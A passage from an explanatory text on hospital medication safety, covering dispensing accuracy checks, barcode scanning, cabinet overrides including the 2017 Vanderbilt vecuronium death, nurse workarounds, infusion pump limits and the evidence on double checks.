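In the manual process, a pharmacy technician reads the order, takes the drug from a shelf and packs it for the ward. A pharmacist then checks the drug against the order and either sends the drug out or hands it back to the technician. *Incidence, type and causes of dispensing errors* (James, Barlow and colleagues, 2009), a review of 60 studies, describes this as the final accuracy check. It is separate from the pharmacist's earlier review of the order.

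Machines can do parts of this work. A repackaging machine removes tablets from the manufacturer's packs and seals them into single doses or into packs for one time of day. A pharmacy robot stores whole packs and identifies them by barcode. When the pharmacy's software produces a label, it also signals the robot, which picks the pack and sends it to the staff by conveyor belt or chute. Some robots also attach the label.

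A dispensing cabinet on a ward just unlocks a drawer when a nurse enters the patient's details, so James and colleagues call it an electronic storage device. The pharmacist therefore does the accuracy check earlier, on the stock that technicians prepare for the cabinet. The nurse makes the final selection, and no pharmacist sees it.

### What the accuracy check catches

The most detailed count comes from a 2006 study by Jennifer Cina and colleagues, which AHRQ's *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate* summarises. Observers followed a hospital pharmacy's work for seven months and inspected doses after pharmacists had checked them. A panel of physicians then judged how dangerous each error was.

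| | Doses | Share of all doses |
|---|---|---|
| Filled by technicians | 140,755 | 100% |
| Contained an error | 5,075 | 3.6% |
| Error caught by the pharmacist | 4,016 | 2.9% |
| Error missed by the pharmacist | 1,059 | 0.75% |
| Missed, and could have injured a patient | 249 | 0.18% |
| Missed, and potentially serious or life-threatening | 72 | 0.05% |

Pharmacists caught 79% of the errors (4,016 of 5,075) and missed 21%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of doses that would have left the pharmacy with an error:

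3.6% × 21% ≈ 0.75%

Of the missed errors, 23.5% were potential adverse drug events. The observers returned the faulty doses before they reached a ward. Otherwise, about one dose in 565 would have left the pharmacy with an error that could injure someone, and one in 2,000 with an error that could do serious harm.

These rates are low, but pharmacies dispense a very large number of doses. At this rate, a pharmacy that dispenses 5.9 million doses a year, as one large Boston hospital did, would send out about 44,000 faulty doses a year, or 120 a day. About 29 of those 120 could injure a patient. Nurses would catch some of the faulty doses, but in Boston in 1993 they caught only about a third of dispensing errors.

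The physicians considered 26 of the errors potentially life-threatening, such as an adult-strength drug sent to a ward for newborns. If the 26 include the two that pharmacists missed, pharmacists caught 92% of these errors, compared with 79% of all errors. Pharmacists may check dangerous drugs more carefully, or an adult dose for a newborn may be easier to notice than a wrong quantity.

Most of the errors occurred while technicians were filling orders for ward cabinets, which received two thirds of all doses. The error rate was 4.2% for cabinets and 6% for carts, which technicians filled with a different mix of less familiar drugs for each patient. AHRQ suggests that repetition contributes to the errors with cabinet stock. Repetition may also make checking harder, because a pharmacist who inspects 100 doses finds about 96 of them correct.

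Two other estimates suggest that pharmacists catch slightly more. In *Frequency, types, and potential clinical significance of medication-dispensing errors*, Bohand, Simon and colleagues studied a French military hospital for two months in 2007. Technicians there filled a cassette with each patient's tablets for the day, a pharmacist checked it, and a nurse checked it again before giving the drugs. The pharmacists caught 155 of the 179 errors found (87%), and the nurses caught the other 24. In one of those 24, a cassette for an 86-year-old woman held 240 mg of verapamil, a heart drug, instead of 40 mg.

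The 87% is an upper limit, because no observer inspected the cassettes after the nurses, so any error that everyone missed was not counted. None of the counted errors reached a patient, but some of the missed ones may have. In an earlier experiment that Bohand and colleagues cite, researchers planted 812 errors, so they knew the true total. Pharmacists missed 100 of them (12.3%).

Incident reports are a poor guide to dispensing errors, as they are to other medication errors. James and colleagues describe a small comparison at a mail-order pharmacy in which observers found 16 errors in 3,337 prescriptions, while the incident forms recorded none.

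### Barcode scanning in the pharmacy

A barcode scanner, which isn't subject to fatigue, compares the product in the technician's hand with the one on the order. In *Medication Dispensing Errors and Potential Adverse Drug Events before and after Implementing*, Poon, Cina and colleagues tested scanning in 2003 and 2004, evidently in the same pharmacy as the earlier study. They inspected 115,164 doses before the pharmacy introduced scanning and 253,984 afterward. Pharmacists continued to check every order by eye, so the results show what scanning added to their check.

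Errors that scanning can detect (a wrong drug, strength or form, or an expired product) fell from 0.37% to 0.06% of doses. Those that could have injured someone fell from 0.17% to 0.04%. Total dispensing errors fell less, from 0.88% to 0.57%, because a scanner doesn't count tablets or attach a missing warning label.

The pharmacy used scanning in three ways, depending on the drug, and the results differed greatly.

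| Drugs | Stocking and retrieval | Scanning when filling | Detectable errors | Potentially harmful ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less common drugs, sent to individual patients for two days | By hand | Every dose | −96% | −97% |
| Common, compact drugs for ward cabinets | Staff scan stock into a motorised carousel, which directs them to the right compartment | One dose per batch | −93% | −86% |
| Common drugs that are bulky or need refrigeration | By hand | One dose per batch | −60% | 2.4 times as common |

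In the last group, the share of doses with a potentially harmful error rose from 0.068% to 0.16%. All 13 life-threatening errors that observers found after the change were in this group, and some involved intravenous heparin, which prevents clotting.

Scanning one dose per batch catches a technician who picks from the wrong shelf, but it rarely catches a few wrong doses mixed in with the right ones. Suppose a technician takes 20 vials from a shelf, and two are the wrong strength because somebody stocked the shelf carelessly. One scan has a 10% chance of catching a wrong vial, whereas scanning all 20 would find both. If the technician goes to the wrong shelf and all 20 vials are wrong, one scan is enough to reveal the error.

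Poon and colleagues conclude that staff should scan every dose. In support, they write in their abstract that staff did so in two set-ups, but according to their methods section, staff did so in only one. The carousel also greatly reduced errors with one scan per batch, probably because staff scanned incoming stock and the machine showed them where to look. Scanning every dose is the simplest protection, but a pharmacy can also reduce errors by preventing mix-ups in its stock.

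Some technicians also bypassed the scanner when a barcode was hard to read by copying and pasting its number into the software. Others handled several drugs at once and mixed them up after the scan. The pharmacy later disabled pasting and limited technicians to one order per trip to the shelves.

Errors on these shelves fell by 60%, but dangerous ones became more common. One likely reason is that scanning eliminated expired drugs, which the physicians had classed as harmless, while new mix-ups between drugs and strengths appeared. A hospital that counted errors without considering how dangerous they were would have judged the system a success for every group of drugs.

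The study compares periods before and after scanning began, and the pharmacy reorganised its work at the same time, so scanning may not account for all of the improvement. Observers visited only during weekday shifts, and the staff knew about the study. Even so, these weaknesses do not easily explain reductions of more than 90%.

### What robots prevent and what they repeat

Bohand and colleagues cite a comparison by Klein and colleagues in which the error rate was 0.84% with manual dispensing and 0.65% with an automated system. The automated system was associated with 19 fewer errors per 10,000 doses, a reduction of about 23%. The reductions with scanning were much larger, although the definitions differ and the results aren't strictly comparable. The carousel was also partly automated, but a technician still took out the drug.

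A robot that identifies packs by barcode should rarely pick the wrong one. The remaining errors are likely to come from the people who load the stock, enter the product data and handle items the machine cannot. James and colleagues report that a heavy workload, interruptions and poor lighting increase dispensing errors. A robot takes over some of the work done in these conditions, but the person who loads it still works in them.

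A loading error can also affect many more patients than a picking error. If a technician fills a repackaging machine's container with 300 tablets of the wrong strength, the machine will seal a wrong tablet into every dose until the container is empty. If this happens once in 1,000 refills, 0.1% of doses will be wrong. A technician who packed the same tablets by hand with a 1% error rate would produce ten times as many wrong doses, but they would be spread across many kinds of mistake.

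The machine is clearly safer on average in this example, and a pharmacist who notices one wrong tablet can recall all 300. But if nobody notices, many patients get the same wrong dose within a few days, and some get it repeatedly. Checking a random sample of the finished doses is a good way to catch this kind of error, because every dose from the container is wrong. The best time to check is still when someone loads the machine.

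Labels can spread errors in the same way. The pharmacy in the scanning study had to put its own barcodes on drugs that arrived without them. If staff put the barcode for one drug on a batch of another, every later scan will match the order, including the nurse's bedside scan. Only someone who looks at the tablet itself or the manufacturer's print on a vial can then catch the error.

### The cabinet override

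Normally, a nurse can take from a dispensing cabinet only the drugs that a pharmacist has approved for that patient. An override, which is different from overriding a drug alert, lets the nurse choose from a longer list before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. Hospitals need this option because a patient who stops breathing can't wait for a pharmacist's review.

An override is dangerous because it removes two safeguards at once. The pharmacist doesn't see the order, and the cabinet no longer limits the nurse to drugs prescribed for the patient. A nurse may take a drug without any order, or look for the right drug and pick one with a similar name.

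Nurses also use overrides when nothing is urgent. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on cabinets, lists reasons including queues at the cabinet, late prescriptions, and confusion about which overrides the hospital allows. KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that some experts consider overrides a daily event at many hospitals. This is an impression, not a measured rate, but it suggests that overrides are too routine to make a nurse stop and think.

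Nurses sometimes bypass other cabinet safeguards in daily use. In *Nurses´ perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets*, a survey of 52 nurses in an operating unit and 29 in intensive care, 94% of the operating unit nurses agreed that colleagues took drugs every day while someone else was logged in. The cabinet's records then don't reliably show who took a drug, which makes errors and misuse harder to investigate. Nearly half of the operating unit nurses scanned the barcode in no more than two of every ten withdrawals, compared with 10% of the intensive care nurses.

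### The death at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville used an override to look for a sedative and instead took out a drug that paralyses the muscles. The patient, Charlene Murphey, died the next day. The fullest account is in the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), which contains federal inspectors' findings and the hospital's reply.

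Murphey, who was 75, had come in with bleeding in the brain and was improving. She was about to have a scan but was afraid of enclosed spaces, so a doctor ordered the sedative midazolam under its brand name, Versed. The order entered the system at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later. The scanning department's nurses declined to give the drug because Murphey would need monitoring. RaDonda Vaught, who was helping out across her unit and training a new colleague, agreed to go.

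Vaught looked for Versed in the patient's list at the cabinet and didn't find it. The cabinet searched by generic name unless the nurse selected brand names, so she would have had to type "midazolam". She used the override, typed "VE" and chose the first drug on the list, which was vecuronium. Doctors use vecuronium to paralyse patients who are on a ventilator. Without the ventilator, the patient stops breathing but remains conscious.

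The cabinet recorded the withdrawal at 2:59, ten minutes after the pharmacist had made midazolam available. Vaught told the inspectors she had been talking to her trainee as she searched. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but did not check the name again. She gave the injection, which she thought was about 1 mg, and left. The radiology staff could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. A transport worker found her unresponsive, and staff called for emergency help at 3:29. They restarted her heart, but her brain had been without oxygen for too long.

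Another nurse later read the label on the vial, and Vaught immediately told the doctors what she had done. The hospital fired her in January. It did not report the death to the state, and the inspectors arrived only in October 2018, after a complaint.

In March 2022, a jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of the lesser charge of criminally negligent homicide (Loller, Associated Press) and of gross neglect of an impaired adult (KFF Health News, *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error*). She received three years' probation and lost her nursing licence. She now gives speeches on hospital safety and automation (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

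### Negligence or design

Both sides at the trial could cite the same events. The table lists what Vaught did at each step alongside what the hospital's equipment and rules permitted.

| Step | What the nurse did | What the hospital's system permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Typed two letters and took the first result | Two letters were enough, and brand names did not appear by default |
| Override | Used it for an order that wasn't an emergency | The cabinet released a paralysing drug after an on-screen warning |
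| Preparation | Mixed a powder, although midazolam comes as a liquid, and did not recheck the name | No second person had to check the vial at the cabinet |
| Injection | Gave the drug without scanning it | Radiology did not yet have barcode scanners |
| Afterwards | Left the patient at once | The medication policies did not specify how to monitor her |

Prosecutors treated the override as reckless and, according to KFF Health News, described Vaught as a nurse who had ignored her training and abandoned her patient. The vial's red cap carried a warning that it contained a paralysing agent. Vaught accepted much of the blame, telling the state nursing board that she had become "complacent" and "distracted" and had missed several chances to check the drug (Kaiser Health News, 2022). In a statement published in Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action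 Plan*, the hospital said that a staff member had bypassed multiple safety mechanisms.

Vaught's defenders argued that the hospital had made overrides routine. KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient’s Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into a Cautionary* recounts that the hospital was introducing a new record system in late 2017, and that other nurses testified they could use overrides to get around delays. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider in Wake of Another Tragic Neuromuscular* argues that the same error could happen anywhere, because many hospitals' cabinets have similar weaknesses.

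The jury's verdict fits parts of both accounts. Roughly, recklessness means ignoring a known risk, while criminal negligence means failing to notice a risk that one clearly should have noticed. Jurors who rejected the recklessness charge may have seen the override that gave Vaught access to the wrong drug as normal practice at Vanderbilt, but still blamed her for not reading the label and missing the warning on the vial.

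The design of the system matters more for preventing the next death. Reading a label is a good safeguard, but every nurse will occasionally fail to do it, and in this case the hospital relied on it almost entirely once the nurse had pressed override. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, also argues that prosecuting such errors will lead staff to hide them, since the threat of punishment can't deter an act that nobody intends. ECRI gives no measurements to support this, but it is plausible. Staff at the Australian hospitals described earlier already reported only about 1% of dangerous prescribing errors, and Vaught had admitted hers within the hour.

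### What changed afterwards

Vanderbilt took vecuronium off the override list in early 2018 but kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, because doctors need it immediately when they have to put in a breathing tube. When a pharmacist typed "RO" into the cabinet during the inspection and selected rocuronium, the drawer opened. The hospital argued that delay was the greater danger and that rocuronium was easy to find under its generic name. But this doesn't protect a nurse who types "RO" for Rocephin, the brand name of a common antibiotic, and takes the first drug on the list.

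After the inspection, the hospital promised stricter procedures. Two nurses would have to independently check any paralysing drug, and managers would review compliance every month until it reached 100%. The medication safety officer would report regularly on overrides. New rules covered monitoring patients during transport and after high-risk drugs, and nurses had to complete training on the rules before starting a shift. NewsChannel 5 reported that the federal government accepted the plan, which let the hospital keep its Medicare payments.

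Most of these measures depend on people following rules, as the earlier safeguards did. Changes to the cabinet itself would be more dependable. If the search had covered both brand and generic names, Vaught would have seen midazolam the first time and would not have needed the override. Requiring five letters would also have separated "verse" from "vecur". Another proposal, in the review of cabinet research, is to allow an override only for a stated medical reason. A nurse who had to enter "anxiety before a scan" could not then have opened a drawer reserved for patients who need a breathing tube.

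## Nurses, barcode scanning and double checks at the bedside

A nurse who picks up the wrong drug, or takes the right drug to the wrong patient, usually has no colleague nearby to notice, and a tablet or injection is hard to undo once the patient has had it. In Boston in 1993, nurses caught 86% of all the medication errors that were intercepted, but staff caught almost none of the errors made when nurses gave drugs to patients.

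Hospitals have since added checks just before the dose. A scanner compares the drug and the patient with the order, an infusion pump can reject an implausible setting, and for some drugs a second nurse repeats the check.

### How barcode administration works

About 98% of US hospitals now have barcode medication administration, which began in Veterans Health Administration hospitals. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes the usual steps. The nurse scans a staff badge to log in, collects the drugs and compares their labels with the patient's electronic medication record. The nurse then scans each drug and the patient's wristband, gives the drugs, and records that the patient has had them.

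If the drug does not match the order or the patient, the computer sounds or displays an alert. The nurse can then fetch the right drug, go to the right patient, or override the alert and enter a reason. An override also lets the nurse give a drug when a barcode is missing or won't scan.

Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, explain that the system can prevent an error only if the nurse handles one patient at a time and completes every scan before giving the dose. Scanning afterwards reveals a mistake too late to prevent it. A nurse who prepares drugs for several patients together can scan them all correctly and still mix them up on the way to the beds.

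Even a perfect scan shows only that the drug matches the order. If a doctor has ordered ten times the right dose and the nurse brings that dose, the computer finds a match. The scanner also can't detect errors made after the scan, such as injecting a liquid meant to be given by mouth. The patient's condition may also have changed since the doctor wrote the order. In one system that Koppel and colleagues studied, instructions about when to withhold a drug were behind an icon that looked the same whether or not there was anything to read, so nurses missed them.

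### Effect on errors

The best-known test of bedside scanning is *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), by Poon's group, which had earlier tested scanning in the pharmacy. Observers at an academic medical centre watched nurses give 14,041 doses on units with and without the technology, and reviewed 3,082 transcribed orders.

| | Without scanning | With scanning | Relative change |
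|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving drugs, except timing errors | 11.5% | 6.8% | −41.4% |
| Potential adverse drug events from these errors | 3.1% | 1.6% | −50.8% |
| Transcription errors | 6.1% | 0% | −100% |

There were about 47 fewer errors per 1,000 doses, including 15 fewer potentially harmful ones. Nurses also gave fewer doses early or late, but the number of potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly.

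The hospital introduced scanning together with an electronic medication record, so the study can't separate their effects. The electronic record almost certainly explains why transcription errors disappeared, because nobody had to copy orders any more. It may also have helped nurses at the bedside, for instance by making orders easier to read. The study was not randomized, and it measured errors that could have caused harm rather than actual injuries. Still, potentially harmful errors fell by half, which is a large effect at a stage where people had previously caught almost no errors.

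In one year of logs from four hospitals on the US East Coast, Koppel and colleagues counted 23,828 scanning alerts after which the nurse apparently switched to a different drug or patient instead of overriding the alert. That is about 65 a day, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans. Some of these nurses would probably have noticed the mistake without the alert, so the count overstates the errors that scanning prevented.

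In 2019 and 2020, observers at a 700-bed hospital in Norway followed 44 nurses, who gave 884 drugs to 213 patients. For 11 of the patients (5%), the scan stopped the nurse from giving a drug that someone had wrongly put in the patient's drawer. This is direct evidence that scanning catches errors in ordinary work, but the observers also saw nurses leave many doses unscanned.

### Why nurses bypass the scanner

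A workaround is an informal way of working that bypasses a step the system requires. Between 2003 and 2006, Koppel and colleagues watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff at five hospitals, attended meetings about the scanners and analysed a month of override records. They found 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes. Nurses left out steps, did them in the wrong order or replaced them with something easier.

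The override records from four of the hospitals give some idea of how often scanning failed. The table lists the main reasons nurses entered for overrides in December 2005. Some overrides count under more than one reason.

| | Drug | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions | 307,698 | 142,203 |
| Overrides with a usable reason | 31,772 (10.3%) | 6,035 (4.2%) |
| Barcode did not scan, with no further explanation | 24,620 | 318 |
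| Barcode missing or unreadable | 5,062 | 3,631 |
| Flat battery, broken scanner or similar | 575 | 1,334 |
| Patient in isolation, off the unit or similar | 259 | 703 |

For about three quarters of the drug overrides, nurses reported only that the barcode would not scan. That could mean a damaged label, a poor scanner or a nurse in a hurry, so a hospital can learn little from it about what to fix. The reasons for patient overrides are more useful, since 60% of them concerned a missing or unreadable wristband. Patients had chewed, soaked or removed their wristbands, and some still wore one from an earlier admission.

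Many of the causes arose before the nurse reached the patient. The pharmacy sometimes sent two 20 mg tablets when the computer would accept only the barcode of a 40 mg tablet. Some carts were too big for the patients' rooms. Staff had covered some drug barcodes with labels reminding nurses to scan them.

In other cases the nurse had to choose between the rule and the patient's immediate needs. An urgent drug might not yet be in the computer because the doctor had ordered it aloud. A sleeping patient's wristband might be under the blankets, or a patient might be in isolation for an infection, where the scanner could become contaminated. Koppel and colleagues point out that such workarounds may be harmless or even good for the patient. A nurse who gives an emergency drug without scanning accepts a small risk of error to avoid a dangerous delay.

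*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) covers 5,793 doses that observers watched in Dutch hospitals. Nurses used at least one workaround for 66% of the doses, though a later paper on the same doses, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, gives 62.7%. The most common workarounds were not scanning at all and not scanning a patient who had no wristband.

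The odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). In 78% of the errors the patient missed a dose, and a nurse who forgets a dose doesn't scan it either, so part of the association may come from how the observers classified forgotten doses. Nurses also take shortcuts when they are busy, which is when they would make more errors anyway. The odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high between 6 and 10 p.m. as in the morning. So the odds ratio doesn't mean that scanning would have prevented two thirds of the errors. Scanning would probably have helped most with the 14% of errors in which the patient received a drug nobody had ordered or a wrong dose.

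In Norway, nurses left 29% of the drugs and 20% of the wristbands unscanned. They scanned 91% of the doses that had a scannable barcode. If they scanned 71% of all doses, only about 78% can have had such a barcode (0.71 ÷ 0.91). Doses without a scannable barcode therefore account for about 22 of the 29 percentage points, and doses that nurses could have scanned but didn't account for the other seven.

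A hospital with these figures would gain more from putting barcodes on its drugs than from reminding nurses to scan. Nurses' habits matter too, since several of the Norwegian nurses said they did not use the scanner every day and tended to stop using it when the ward was busy. Grailey, Brazier and Franklin (2024), in *Raising the barcode*, tested giving nurses on five wards feedback about their scanning. Scanning increased for six weeks, then levelled off over the remaining 12.

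### A complete record of a wrong dose

When a nurse skips a scan, the computer usually records an override, but some workarounds, such as scanning a copy of a patient's wristband barcode, aren't recorded this way. Koppel and colleagues found these copies on carts, doorjambs, clipboards, supply cupboards and the scanners themselves. Some nurses carried them on belt rings or wore several around a sleeve.

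Suppose a nurse has evening tablets for Mr Adams in room 4 and Mr Brown in room 5. The cart doesn't fit through the doors, so the nurse keeps copies of both men's barcodes on the cart. In the corridor, the nurse scans Mr Adams's copy and then his tablets. The computer finds a match and records that Mr Adams received the right drug and dose at 8:02 p.m. A colleague asks a question, and the nurse then walks into room 5 and gives Mr Adams's tablets to Mr Brown.

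The scan correctly showed that the tablets matched Mr Adams's barcode, but it could show that they matched the man in the bed only if the barcode was on his wrist. Anyone who later read the record would find a complete scan and no alert or override. If Mr Brown then became dizzy, staff would find no explanation in his own record, because it would not list the drug.

Other workarounds can produce the same mismatch between the record and the dose.

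| Workaround | What the computer records | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning one packet four times for a dose of four tablets | The full dose of the right drug | One of the other packets held a different strength or drug |
| Recording the dose before the patient swallows it | The patient took it | The patient refused it or left it on the table |
| Scanning a 10 mg syringe of morphine and giving 4 mg | 10 mg | The patient received 4 mg, and the next nurse thinks it was 10 mg |
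| Scanning barcodes after taking the tablets out of their packets | The right drugs | The nurse mixed up loose tablets on the cart |

A count of overrides can therefore be misleading. If nurses on one ward enter "wristband missing" whenever a patient has no wristband, and nurses on another scan copied barcodes instead, the second ward will record fewer overrides and appear safer. Hospitals often aim to scan 95% of drugs and patients, and pressure to meet such a target could encourage copying. To find copied barcodes, someone has to watch nurses at work or search the records for impossible sequences, such as one nurse scanning six patients in six rooms within a minute.

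The best remedy depends on why the copies exist. If the carts are too big, nurses need a scanner they can carry to the bed. If wristbands keep falling apart, the hospital needs better ones and a printer on the ward. If the hospital bans copies without fixing the cause, nurses will probably find another workaround.

### Infusion pumps with dose limits

Scanning a bag of fluid confirms which drug is in it, but for an infusion the nurse also has to set how fast the drug flows. Many newer pumps contain a drug library, a list of acceptable dose ranges that the hospital has chosen. The nurse selects the drug and its concentration and enters a rate, and the pump calculates the dose:

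dose per hour = rate × concentration

If the dose is above a soft limit, the pump displays an alert that the nurse can override. If it is above a hard limit, the pump will not start until the nurse changes the setting.

Suppose a doctor orders 1,000 units of heparin an hour and the bag contains 100 units per millilitre, so the correct rate is 10 ml an hour. The hospital has set the soft limit at 2,000 units an hour and the hard limit at 4,000.

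| Error | Dose the pump calculates | Dose the patient gets | Response of the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse enters 100 ml an hour | 10,000 units | 10,000 units | Blocks the infusion |
| Nurse enters 25 ml an hour | 2,500 units | 2,500 units | Alert that the nurse can override |
| Nurse enters 18 ml an hour | 1,800 units | 1,800 units | None |
| Bag is twice as concentrated as the nurse selected | 1,000 units | 2,000 units | None |
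| Nurse connects the infusion to the wrong patient | 1,000 units | 1,000 units nobody ordered | None |

The pump's dose limits are good at catching an extra zero, which is one of the most dangerous slips. They can't catch an error that results in a plausible dose, because the pump compares the setting with a range for all patients, not with the patient's order. If a nurse enters only a rate, without selecting a drug from the library, the pump applies no dose limits.

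The soft limit involves the same trade-off as the threshold for a drug alert. If the hospital lowered it to 1,200 units an hour, the pump would catch the 18 ml error, but it would also interrupt many correct infusions. A pump's log records an override but not the order, so someone has to compare the log with the order to find out whether the nurse was right.

Some hospitals connect their pumps to the electronic record. The nurse scans the patient, the bag and the pump, and the system sends the ordered rate to the pump for the nurse to confirm. This prevents typing errors, such as entering 18 instead of 10. It does not correct a wrong order, and if the nurse scans a copy of another patient's wristband, the system will send that patient's settings to the pump.

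### What a second nurse adds

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent double check, the second nurse repeats the whole check without being told the first nurse's result. A check is "primed" if the first nurse shares information, for example by holding up a syringe and asking, "This is 2.5 ml, isn't it?" The second nurse may then see what they expect, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias.

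Hospital rules do not always make this distinction. Researchers who compared the policies of NHS trusts found that all required double checks for controlled drugs but differed widely on insulin and other injections for adults. Most policies did not stress that the second check should be independent or explain why.

Until recently, there was little evidence that double checking works. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, rated only three as good quality. Of those three, one found significantly fewer errors with double checks, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 studies examined whether double checks reduce harm. People often cite a figure that double checks detect 93% to 97% of errors, but the source study did not describe how staff performed the checks.

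*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) compared pairs of nurses with single nurses in a simulated case. The pairs found more errors but still missed many. Whether pairs also do better on a ward, where no researcher is asking them to check, depends on how they carry out the check.

### 5,140 doses at a children's hospital

The most detailed study of double checks in ordinary work is Westbrook, Li and Raban's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021). Observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. The hospital required an independent double check for most drugs. According to Health System Sustainability's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, the exceptions included oral antibiotics, vitamins,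 creams and laxatives.

| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Double-checked | about 94% | 416 (26%) |
| Odds of an error with a double check, relative to doses without one | 0.89 (not significant) | 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95) |

The nurses nearly always did the required double checks, but only about 1% of these checks were independent. In 93% of cases, the nurses shared information as they worked. These "primed" checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each and had no significant advantage over a check by one nurse.

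The study found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit from primed checks. Nurses skipped so few of the required checks that the comparison group contained only about 200 doses. Those doses were probably unusual in some way, since a nurse may skip the second check in an emergency or when nobody else is free. A large benefit is unlikely given this result, and primed checks take so much time that a modest one wouldn't justify them.

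Optional double checks were associated with fewer errors, about 29 per 100 doses compared with 37 for doses that one nurse checked. A nurse who asks for an optional check probably has a specific doubt, and a colleague who hears that doubt has a reason to look carefully. But careful nurses may ask for more checks and also make fewer errors, or nurses may ask when the ward is quiet and errors are less likely anyway. Westbrook and colleagues observed what nurses chose to do, so the study can't separate these explanations.

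### The randomized trial of 2026

If primed checks do little, the obvious remedy is to make them independent. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, which Westbrook's group published in March 2026, tested this with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals in 41 two-hour simulations, each with two nurses. The nurses gave sets of drugs in which the researchers had planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes as an independent pair. The order of the two conditions was random.

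| Nurses | Errors detected, single check | Errors detected, independent double check | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| At least five years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |

Pairs of nurses detected more errors overall, but only experienced nurses benefited from pairing. Early-career nurses detected slightly fewer errors in pairs, though this decline could easily be due to chance. The difference between the groups is probably real, since their confidence intervals barely overlap, but it comes from a secondary analysis of a fairly small number of nurses.

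The study attributes part of the problem to social loafing, in which people make less effort on a task they share. To test this, it compared the same nurses checking alone and as the first checker in a pair. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone. In pairs, they may have relied on the colleague who would check after them, especially a more senior one.

The magazine article *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) states that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. In the trial, however, two nurses together caught more errors than one. The 10% appears to describe the first checker's own performance, before the second nurse had looked. Reduced effort by the first checker is a real drawback of double checking, but in this trial the second nurse more than made up for it.

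If each nurse caught 66.3% of errors and the two missed errors independently, a pair would catch about 89% (1 − 0.337²), but the pairs caught only 78%. Social loafing may explain part of the gap, and some errors may also have been hard for everyone to see.

The detection rates in the simulation are also probably higher than a hospital could expect in practice. There were 640 chances to detect an error in 1,160 doses, so the nurses had good reason to keep looking. They were not caring for other patients at the same time, and most said that independent double checks would not be feasible on a busy ward.

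### Which doses need a second nurse

An independent double check took almost five minutes longer per set of drugs than a single check (4.96 minutes, 95% confidence interval 2.10 to 7.83). Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on how often a dangerous error is present. Suppose one set in 100 contains one, and a second nurse raises the chance of detecting it by 11.4 percentage points, as in the trial. Then

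extra nursing time per additional error caught = 4.96 minutes ÷ (0.01 × 0.114) ≈ 73 hours

If one set in ten contains a dangerous error, the figure falls to about seven hours. Spending seventy-three hours may be reasonable to prevent a death, but not a wrong dose of a laxative.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices supports independent double checks but wants hospitals to reserve them for the drugs and steps where an error would do the most harm. If nurses have to check dozens of drugs a day in pairs, the second nurse comes to sign routinely without looking, so fewer checks, done properly, would catch more errors. Koppel and colleagues saw this kind of routine signing at hospitals with barcode systems, where the computer required a second nurse's confirmation and nurses gave it without reviewing the drug.

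Westbrook would go further and let nurses decide when they need a second check. She estimates that one children's hospital spent about 300 nursing hours a day on second checks, which cost about A$4.5 million a year in salaries. Nurses also have to find and interrupt a colleague, which can delay pain relief or antibiotics. She also cites a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 patients.

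That result is reassuring but not conclusive. Deaths from drug errors are so rare that one unit could hardly detect an increase, and the reliability of the finding on errors depends on how the unit counted them. If it relied on staff reports, it would have missed most errors both before and after the change.

For most drugs, the evidence supports dropping the compulsory check, since nurses rarely perform it independently and nobody has shown that the primed version helps. The optional checks at the children's hospital also suggest that nurses can often tell when they need a colleague. But nurses have to doubt themselves before they ask for help, and the nurse at Vanderbilt had no doubts because she thought she was holding a sedative. A compulsory independent check therefore still makes sense for a drug such as vecuronium, which nurses rarely give and which can kill within minutes. To keep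 the check independent, the second nurse should start from the order and the vial, and the first should not say what the drug is supposed to be.

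## Why several checks in a row can miss the same error

A dose passes through several checks because each one should catch some of the errors that the one before it missed. Under a simple assumption, the share of doses that still reach patients with an error is a product:

errors reaching patients = initial error rate × miss rate of the first check × miss rate of the second check × …

In the hospital pharmacy that Jennifer Cina's team observed, technicians filled 3.6% of doses wrongly and pharmacists missed 21% of those errors. In Leape and colleagues' Boston study, about two thirds of dispensing errors also got past the nurses. Combining the three figures gives

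3.6% × 21% × 67% ≈ 0.5%

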